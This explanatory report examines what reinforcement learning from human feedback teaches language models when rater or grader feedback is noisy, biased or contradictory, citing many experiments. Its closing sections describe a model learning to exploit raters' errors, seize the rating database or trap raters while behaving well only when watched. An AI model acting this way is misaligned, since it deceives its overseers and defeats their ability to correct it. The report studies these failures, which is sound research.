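# What reinforcement learning teaches models when human feedback is inconsistent or wrong

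## How models are trained on human judgement, and how that judgement goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use these methods to train it to follow instructions, write working programs and decline some requests. The reward may come from a rater (a person who judges the model's outputs), a network that imitates raters, or a program that checks answers. Raters make mistakes, contradict themselves and disagree with one another, but the training procedure turns all their verdicts into rewards. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from such rewards. It might learn to do the task the raters had in mind, to accept correction, or to guess what a rater will approve.

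### Training on comparisons

The standard way of using raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, name GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the models whose training rests on it. The method starts from a model that developers have already tuned on example answers. A rater reads a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict a large collection of such choices. The reward model assigns each output a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two numbers into a probability:

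P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model scores each output, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will choose the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as minimising the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the output the rater chose, r_l is the score of the other output, and σ is the logistic function. If raters judge one pair many times and choose output A in 68% of cases, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75.

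The reward model then stands in for the raters. The model in training, known as the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, writes answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. The reward model is a reliable guide only to outputs resembling those that raters compared, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

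average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution for a prompt x and an output y:

π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting policy writes two programs equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. The trained policy writes the higher-scoring program 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. A one-point scoring mistake therefore has a modest effect when the penalty is heavy, but almost completely determines which of the two programs the policy writes when the penalty is light. An output that the starting policy almost never wrote also stays rare unless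 its reward is very large. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, uses the same solution to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Training on automatic checks

Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without raters for part of the training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1: the first round of reinforcement learning used rules alone, such as matching final answers and running code, and a later round added preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several outputs for the same prompt and computes an advantage for each:

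A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. Suppose two of eight programs pass their tests, with a pass worth 1 and a failure 0. Each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose outputs all get the same score contributes almost nothing to learning, however many of them are wrong. Adding a constant to every reward also changes nothing, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) spells out. The same is true of comparisons, where only r_A − r_B enters the formula. So a grader who is equally generous to every output does no harm, but one who mistakenly raises one output above another does.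 The group formula magnifies such errors when they are rare. If all eight programs are wrong and the grader passes one by mistake, that program gets +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each program that passed in the first example.

### Four faults in a rater's verdicts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own test cases and run the code.

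Raters sometimes click the wrong button. Pan and colleagues write μ for the chance that a good output gets a bad verdict (a false negative) and ν for the chance that a bad output gets a good one (a false positive). If each rate is the same for every program and every prompt, the mistakes are **random noise**, even if the two rates differ. A hurried rater, for example, probably misses real bugs more often than they imagine false ones. On one view, which the next section explores, random noise does little more than slow learning.

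**Systematic error** makes μ or ν depend on the program or the prompt. If the rater never tries an empty list as input, every program that fails only on empty lists will pass every time. A rater may also favour programs with long comments because they look careful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a liking for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data. Xu and colleagues consider it unfounded to assume that errors are independent of content, and they estimate a separate chance of a flipped label for each pair from features such as the length of the outputs. More raters help only if their habits differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that influences average out as labels accumulate if they are independent across raters and centred on a stable preference, but a persistent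 shift in one direction remains. The paper proposes that distressing work causes such a shift by changing what raters reward, but this is still a hypothesis, and its rate has not been measured. The ten-minute experiment provides firmer evidence of systematic error. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the model's outputs more often although correctness had not improved, and they passed a larger share of the wrong ones.

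Two raters can also **disagree** when both have read the code carefully. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts judge 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Three experts scored each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), and any two of them differed by 1.74 points on average. For one pair of Fibonacci programs, one expert chose 5, strongly preferring the heavily commented version, while the other two chose 1. None of them was mistaken; they had different tastes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also traces disagreement to the material and to the design of the rating task, and an ambiguous specification can lead raters with identical tastes to disagree.

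**Contradictory rewards** arise when the same program passes one day and fails another. The rater may have made a mistake or changed their mind, or a different rater may have judged it the second time. In a clear example from outside coding, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They infer that the rater had no preference to report. When two raters contradict each other because their standards differ, the model can learn a rule if it is told which rater gave each reward. Otherwise, the rewards simply conflict.

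### How often labels are wrong or disputed

Published estimates run from about 1% to nearly 50%, largely because they measure different things.

One way to measure a rater's consistency is to ask for the same judgement again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when their first verdict had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better". The scale allowed ties, so some of the other 24 verdicts may have changed to "about the same" rather than reversed. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in existing data for near-identical items rated by the same person, and counted scores 15 points or more apart on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By that measure, raters were inconsistent on 20%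 of such items in PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because four of the seven pairs of prompts used to calculate it differed in ways that should have changed the score. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart.

Other studies measure how often different raters agree on the same item. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), experts sorted code-review comments into bug reports, valid suggestions and noise, and pairs of experts agreed 48% to 75% of the time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on legal answers, where the raters had a rubric.

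In general chat data, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted pairs on which raters favoured opposite answers, excluding those where nobody felt strongly. These disputes made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The paper then assigned causes to samples of the disputes, often more than one per dispute. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the outputs played a part in 14% and 24%. This evidence suggests that most of the disputes are about taste or vague prompts. Better instructions can reduce some of this disagreement. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) rewrote its guidance, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

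If a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and raters err independently at the same rate, 80% agreement implies that each rater is wrong about 11% of the time, and 63% agreement implies about 25%. But raters who share a blind spot can agree perfectly and all be wrong. For example, if neither of two raters tests a piece of code on an empty list, both will miss a bug that appears only in that case, and their agreement rate won't reveal it.

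The widest range of estimates comes from Cleanlab, a tool that searches for suspect labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues ran it over five public datasets in an earlier paper, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. Nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were mistakes. Part of the 39% may come from converting HH-RLHF's comparisons into scores for single outputs, since an output can win its comparison and still be poor. There is also separate reason to doubt HH-RLHF's labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited fifty participants, who agreed with them only 56% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, and the agreement between researchers and raters reported for the original data was 63%.

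Wu also tested how firmly people hold their judgements. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked participants to justify their choice secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials. This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak safeguard. The 91% is not an error rate, however, because participants had chosen freely before the swap and could no longer see the two answers side by side.

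### Four dispositions that earn the same reward

Suppose the feedback is right because the rater tests every program thoroughly and rewards the ones that work. At least four dispositions would produce working programs and earn the same reward, so the rewards cannot distinguish between them. The model might aim to do the task well. It might value correction, and so invite the rater's verdicts and act on them. It might choose whatever it predicts a typical rater will approve. Or it might predict what each individual rater will approve, using any clue about who is judging.

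The differences appear once a rater makes a mistake or the reward disappears. The table describes each disposition on its own, but a real model could have a mix of them.

| Disposition | Most raters never test empty lists, but one always does | A rater wrongly faults a correct program | The model finds a bug after approval, with no reward at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task well | Handles empty lists for everyone | Defends the program | Fixes the bug |
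| Valuing correction | Points out the untested case so that raters can revise their verdicts | States its objection, then makes the change if the rater insists | Reports the bug and asks for review |
| Predicting raters in general | Writes what most raters pass, for everyone | Gives way if raters usually reward giving way | Has no approval to gain by mentioning it |
| Predicting each rater | Handles empty lists only for the rater who tests them | Gives way if this rater rewards it | Has no approval to gain by mentioning it |

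A model can accept corrections without valuing them. It accepts a correction when it changes what it did after a rater or user objects. Any of the four would do that when the objection is sound and a reward follows, so a high rate of accepted corrections in training is weak evidence of the motive. A model that values correction also seeks it out and accepts it for its own sake, even when doing so brings no reward or lowers approval. Corrigibility, the disposition to let overseers correct, change or stop a system, lies between accepting correction and valuing it. A corrigible model must not resist correction, but it could meet that requirement without ever volunteering that it had made a mistake.

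When some rewards are wrong, which of these dispositions training strengthens depends on the kind of fault. A misplaced click gives none of the four a reliable advantage, because no policy can anticipate it. A rater who never tests programs on an empty list will reward the two predictors every time for a program that fails that test, provided it has some other feature the rater likes better. If a colleague does run the test, only the model that tells the two raters apart can earn rewards from both.

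## The view that random mistakes only slow learning

On this view, random mistakes weaken the training signal but don't change its direction, so more labels or more training can make up for them. The argument is based on a short calculation about flipped labels. Some experiments support it, including one in which a model trained with 40% of its rewards reversed did almost as well as a model trained with no reversed rewards. In other experiments, noise made models much worse. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each experiment counted as noise.

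### Flipped comparisons

Suppose careful raters would prefer output A to output B with probability p, and each recorded choice then flips with probability e, whatever the outputs contain. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

The distance from an even split is therefore (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The flips shrink A's lead, but A stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the reward model learns to score B higher.

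If p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.74, and the best-fitting reward gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. With β = 1, a policy that starts by writing A and B equally often ends up writing A 2.8 times as often as B, compared with nine times as often if the labels were clean.

Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With e = 0.2 no gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the gap for a pair with p = 0.99 drops from 4.60 to 1.35, which is only slightly larger than the gap for the pair with p = 0.9. Gaps between scores have to add up (the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C), so a reward model can't match all the compressed gaps at once. It still learns the right ranking if raters compare every pair of outputs equally often and provide enough labels. When two outputs are close, the number of labels needed to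 tell which one raters prefer grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at a flip rate of 40%.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for direct preference optimisation and similar methods. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each correct verdict, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are well separated and there are plenty of examples, the error on new examples stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. At a flip rate of one half, the expected error is exactly one half. If the clusters overlap, it takes far more data to keep the error as low at the same flip rate.

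### Losses that undo the shrinkage

Developers who know e can build the flips into the formula that the reward model fits, replacing σ(r_A − r_B) with

(1 − 2e) × σ(r_A − r_B) + e

To match an observed preference of 74%, σ(r_A − r_B) must now equal 0.9, and the gap returns to 2.20. Another correction keeps the original formula and reweights the loss. If ℓ is the loss on the recorded choice and ℓ′ the loss on the opposite choice, developers minimise

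[(1 − e)ℓ − eℓ′] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label. But the correction makes training less stable, because individual labels affect the model much more as e rises. The weights on ℓ and ℓ′ are 1.33 and −0.33 at e = 0.2, and 3 and −2 at e = 0.4.

Both corrections depend on a good estimate of e. If the true rate is 0.2 and developers assume 0.25, the first correction turns the observed 74% into a preference of 98% and a gap of 3.89. If they assume 0.3, it produces an impossible probability of 1.1, and the fitted gap grows without limit. Developers also can't determine e from single votes. An observed 74% might come from raters who make mistakes one time in five, or from careful raters of whom about a quarter prefer B, in which case the correction suppresses a real minority preference.

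Asking the same rater twice helps estimate how often they make random mistakes. If the rater's preference is fixed and each answer has an independent probability e of being a mistake, the two answers match with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 68% consistency that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found over three days would then imply e = 0.2, although some of those raters may have changed their minds.

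### Noisy passes and failures

The argument carries over to graders that only pass or fail an output. With a false-negative rate μ and a false-positive rate ν, a right output earns its reward with probability 1 − μ and a wrong one with probability ν. The difference is

J = (1 − μ) − ν = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Statisticians call J Youden's index. When right and wrong outputs are misgraded at the same rate, e, J equals 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrank the comparisons. Group relative policy optimisation divides differences in reward by s, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so in a large group the expected gap in advantage between a right output and a wrong one is J/s. If half the outputs are right, a perfect grader gives a gap of 2. A grader with 10% false negatives and 20% false positives has J = 0.7 and gives a gap of 1.41.

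Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where repeated updates of this size lead. They treat each prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of solving it, some right and some wrong, and follow the total probability b of the wrong ones. In the simplest version, with one right way and one wrong way,

rate of change of b = −η × (J/s) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction. If J is positive, b falls towards zero and the model learns. If J is zero, b has no tendency to move. If J is negative, b rises towards one and the model unlearns what it knew. Learning is fastest when right and wrong outputs are mixed, and it never starts if the model never writes a right output, because the updates then have nothing to reinforce. A smaller positive J slows the journey without changing its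 end: Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

When training penalises moving away from the starting policy, random mistakes also lower the accuracy the policy finally reaches. A policy that is right with probability a earns an average reward of ν + J × a, so the exact solution under a penalty of strength β multiplies the starting odds of a right output by exp(J/β). Starting from even odds with β = 0.5, the policy ends at 88% right outputs with a perfect grader and 73% with a grader whose J is 0.5. Halving β, unlike training for longer, raises the second figure to 88%. Rad and colleagues likewise find that under a penalty the group method settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J.

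They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight outputs per problem and no penalty. They flipped the verdict on each output independently and ran every setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| False negatives | False positives | J | Held-out problems solved after training |
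|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The turn at J = 0 is clear, but accuracy collapses faster at J = −0.1 than such a small value would suggest. Rad and colleagues suspect that overlong outputs, which automatically scored zero, pushed the true J lower. The claim that noisy training ends at the same accuracy as clean training remains a prediction, because the runs stopped while the gaps were still wide. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this claim with two smaller Qwen models on school maths problems, adding computation by generating more outputs per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more computation.

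The two settings with J = 0.3 also differ, and the formula for the advantage explains why. When only 12.8% of outputs are right, J/s is 1.56 with the false negatives and 0.68 with the false positives. False positives affect the wrong outputs, which are the large majority, so they add much more variation to the rewards. This may not hold for a model that is usually right. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates from 5% to 50% on programming tasks and found no general reason to prefer one kind of error. The highest average test reward during a run was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.781 with both at 50%, and between 0.82 and 0.91 for all other combinations. Most combinations had only one run, and a run's highest reward doesn't show whether performance later declined.

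### Correcting a noisy grader

If μ and ν are known, replacing each reward r with (r − ν)/J removes the bias. With the 10% and 20% rates above, a pass gets a reward of 1.14 and a failure gets −0.29, so right outputs average 1 and wrong ones average 0. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction of this type and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate.

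In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) address how much these corrections help, among other questions. They point out that developers must apply the corrections after normalising the group's rewards, because normalisation removes any constant shift or rescaling and would cancel a correction made earlier. They report that Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected outputs to a small checking model. When the grader rejected right answers because of their format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2, but with real graders the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates the flip rates before correcting for them, and Gupta and Joshi put its gains at up to 6.7 points on maths.

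Both papers also contain evidence that uncorrected noise can do lasting damage within a normal training budget. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, one of Meta's Llama models fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside the training task. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They omitted clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change an output's probability, and restoring it recovered about 6 points. The theory itself predicts lower accuracy when training has a fixed budget or such a penalty.

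### Reversing 40% of the rewards

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate random mistakes comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every right answer to those problems scored 0 and every wrong answer scored 1. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, started at 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of the training problems. Training collapsed when rewards were reversed on 50%.

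This test is harder than it may look because J is −1 on a reversed question, so the feedback on every attempt is misleading. J is positive only when averaged over all questions, at 0.2, so what the model learned from the other 60% must have carried over. Lv and colleagues say that flipping individual outputs instead would only slow training. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite pattern in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Reversing whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

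The algorithms may explain the difference. Lv and colleagues used a method that compares each reward with a learned estimate, whereas group methods compare the rewards of outputs in the same group. If all eight outputs in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, and the model learns nothing from that group. Reversing only one reward gives that output an advantage of −2.65, so the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

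In a further experiment, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded Qwen for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the outputs grew so long that they hit the length limit without giving an answer. So Qwen could reach most of the accuracy it got from answer-based rewards by using reasoning habits it already had, with no information about which answers were right. Similar accuracy after clean and noisy training is therefore weak evidence that the noise averaged out. Llama-3.1-8B, which started with weaker reasoning skills, fell to 0% accuracy when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

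*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a model's tolerance of reward errors depends on how well it already fits the task, and that models improved on some tasks they already fit well even with random rewards. In an extreme case described by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-trained variant, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so there is little evidence of tolerance in other model families.

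Some of the evidence for this view comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B, a fully open model, and a small Qwen model on sums of decimals. They generated new sums, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Moderate random noise delayed both models' learning without much effect on their final accuracy, though Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo finished lower when the grader rejected half of its right answers.

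### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of real graders' mistakes. An automatic checker with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time it grades the same answer. They also found that many keys in an earlier dataset of supposedly incorrect keys were correct, and removed 16.4% of the dataset after checking it with other models and by hand.

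Qwen2.5-Math-7B was then trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, whose answer keys were all wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower across three families of competition problems than when trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. When half the keys were wrong, Cai and colleagues' false-negative correction, applied with the true error rates, did not consistently improve results.

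These keys came from Qwen's own wrong answers, so they were easy for the model to match, and its average reward in training was 149% higher than with correct keys. On each such question, a right answer always fails and one wrong answer always passes, which makes J negative there. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the result doesn't contradict the work on random flips, because the errors were of a different kind, which this report calls systematic. The effect of such errors varies between models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were corrupted, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems.

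Zhu and Kang's other experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. They used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answer keys, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. Both right and wrong answers almost never match a random number, so J is close to zero and the simple model predicts no systematic change. That prediction describes an average over many updates, and a real run can still move far from a good starting point. The size of the rare rewards may partly explain the drop. In a group of 16 outputs, a single accidental match gets an advantage of +3.87, so a few coincidences can produce large updates that have nothing to do with the task.

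Zhu and Kang also checked 600 database questions from a public dataset and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original versions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Human annotators had made these mistakes during ordinary work, so this experiment is the closest of the group to the errors developers face.

### Errors that average zero

A reward model can turn random mistakes in human feedback into lasting errors. When a grader's labels flip at random, any mistake is independent of the last, even on the same output. A reward model learns once, from a limited number of labels, and random mistakes in those labels leave fixed errors in its scores. If it scores an output too highly, it does so every time. These errors may average zero over all outputs, but training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring outputs, where overestimates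 are more common.

Lv and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much reward model errors harm the trained policy. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with reward models that picked the better of two answers 85%, 75% or 65% of the time, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies. The win rate of the policy trained with the most accurate reward model exceeded its loss rate by 4 percentage points against the policy trained with the 75% model, and by 25 points against the one trained with the 65% model. The least accurate reward model also gave less varied scores, so accuracy may not account for the whole difference.

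Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse stronger selection in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve, half of any unusually high score is error on average. Picking the top scorer among 1,000 outputs then yields a score about 4.6 standard deviations of V above average, of which 2.3 are true value, so selection still finds better outputs.

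Whether choosing outputs with higher scores also raises their true value depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose true value follows a bell curve, so that about one in 10²³ outputs is more than 10 standard deviations above average. Suppose also that the chance of an error above x, in the same units, is 1/x³, or one in a thousand at x = 10. Nearly every output that scores above 10 then scores that high because of error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if true value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people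 make it a target.

The usual KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Suppose a policy writes outputs with errors above t in a fraction 1/t of cases and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least about 1. With the 1/x³ tail, the divergence from the starting policy is about 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000, so the same gain requires almost no divergence when t is large. With a tail that falls as e^(−x), the divergence is about 0.94 at t = 100 and approaches 1 as t grows. Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy earns an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small divergence. If value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises true value without limit.

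The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on the algorithm. Pass-or-fail rewards avoid this particular problem because they have no extreme values. To test whether reward models also avoid it, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. The scores looked close to a bell curve. A direct search for high-scoring text found only strings so improbable that writing the best of them 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of divergence and raise average reward by roughly 0.02. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, though only for the models tested. Kwa and colleagues also think the assumption that error is independent of true value probably fails in practice.

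In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant says an approximate reward is good enough if it is approximately right everywhere. If every score is within c of the true value, the top-scoring output can be at most 2c worse than the best one. An average error of zero does not guarantee this. The participant thinks human ratings fall well short of being approximately right everywhere, because in many situations they are predictably far from what people want.

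### What noise rewards a model for knowing

Suppose rater i makes random mistakes, with a false-positive rate ν_i and an index J_i. A policy that gives this rater a right output with probability a earns an average reward of ν_i + J_i × a. As long as J_i is positive, the way to earn more is to be right more often. This holds for a careful rater with J = 0.9 and for a careless one with J = 0.3, so a model gains nothing by working out which of them is judging. It also gains nothing by trying to predict mistakes that follow no pattern.

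Random mistakes in feedback don't favour a model that cares about the task over one that aims to please its raters, because both earn the most reward by being right. The view therefore explains why random mistakes alone would not teach a model to study its raters, but it doesn't show which motive the model started with. However, if random mistakes leave lasting errors in a fixed reward model's scores, a policy can learn to exploit those errors, even though raters would not keep repeating the original mistakes.

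## The view that mistakes teach a model to predict its raters

On this view, a capable model trained on ratings learns its raters' systematic errors along with the task, because using those errors earns more reward than ignoring them. Random errors have no pattern to learn. Some people who hold this view also expect the model to end up aiming for high ratings rather than for what the raters wanted. The best predictor of ratings accounts for the raters' errors almost by definition. Whether training makes a model aim for high ratings is much less certain, and most of the dispute is about that.

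### Why the best predictor includes the errors

The best-known statement of the view is item 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns perfectly from their feedback learns a distorted description of what people want. He regards this as a fact about the environment that holds for any learning method. The best explanation of the ratings has to predict the extra points that raters give by mistake.

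Whether mistakes are "compactly describable" affects how much a model must learn to predict them. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 programs and wrongly passes 100 of them. If the mistakes are random, a model can reproduce the verdicts only by memorising which 100 programs were wrongly passed. That takes about 464 bits of information and doesn't help predict the verdict on the next program. If all 100 programs fail only on an empty list, the model can instead learn one rule, that the rater ignores what a program does with an empty list. The rule stays the same length however many programs the rater judges, and it also helps predict the next verdict. A model that predicted verdicts only from whether programs work would get about 10% of them wrong.

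Yudkowsky also claims in item 20 that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, points out in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre, that this claim only describes what happens if a model tries to maximise those rewards. It could be true even if developers trained a model on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, asked it for more happy people and got what they wanted. Wentworth argues separately that training produces a model that tries to maximise the rewards.

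### Two concepts and one reward

Wentworth's argument has five steps:

1. By learning to predict the world, a model forms a roughly human concept of happiness, or of whatever else the raters care about. It needs no ratings for this, and having the concept doesn't mean that the model plans around it.
2. The model also forms a concept of the process that produces its ratings.
3. Training leads the model to aim its plans at one of its concepts. Wentworth assumes this step.
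4. Whenever the ratings and people's happiness come apart in training, a model that aims at ratings earns more. Training therefore favours that aim.
5. After training, the model keeps the same aim and has more power to pursue it.

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about the first step. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky would expect a model to lack the human concept and end up aiming at something alien.

A small example shows how much the argument depends on its fourth step. Suppose that on 95% of prompts raters give the best output the highest rating, and that on the other 5% they reward a bad output and reject the good one. With a reward of 1 for approval, a model that always produces the best output averages 0.95, and a model that predicts ratings perfectly and always produces the top-rated output averages 1. But a model that predicted ratings wrongly on 6% of prompts, and lost the reward each time,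 would average 0.94, less than the model that always produces the best output. The argument therefore applies most strongly to models that can predict people's judgments accurately.

Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward would be catastrophic rather than cause limited harm. Wentworth doubts that ratings are only slightly wrong, and he gives everyday examples. By his estimate, queues took up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it, so a rating given afterwards would badly misrepresent the day. Such examples show that ratings are unreliable, but explaining why anyone would die requires considering what a much more powerful model would do with the same aim.

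Wentworth describes three possible outcomes, depending on what the model's concept of the rating process refers to. If it is a person's reaction to a few snapshots of the world, the model arranges whatever the snapshots will show and neglects everything else. If it is the actual raters, the model might lock them into mechanical suits that keep pressing the approval button. If it is the stored ratings, the model takes over the database and fills it with approvals.

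Tyre objects that developers would simulate this kind of behaviour in training and penalise it heavily. Wentworth answers that the penalty would teach the wrong lesson. A model with an accurate picture of its training would leave the simulated raters alone because the real people watching the simulation would rate it badly for trapping them. Outside the simulation, the same model would have reason to trap the real raters, because doing so would produce good ratings. This requires an accurate picture of where its ratings come from, but no deception or planning beyond a single task.

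### Reporting what is true or what a person would conclude

Tyre and Wentworth agree that this problem would largely disappear if raters knew everything, because ratings in training would then never differ from what people want. Wentworth adds that the training data still would not determine whether the model learned to pursue high ratings or what people want, and the difference could appear later. Tyre suggests that it might be enough for raters to have all the information the model has, and Wentworth answers "maybe".

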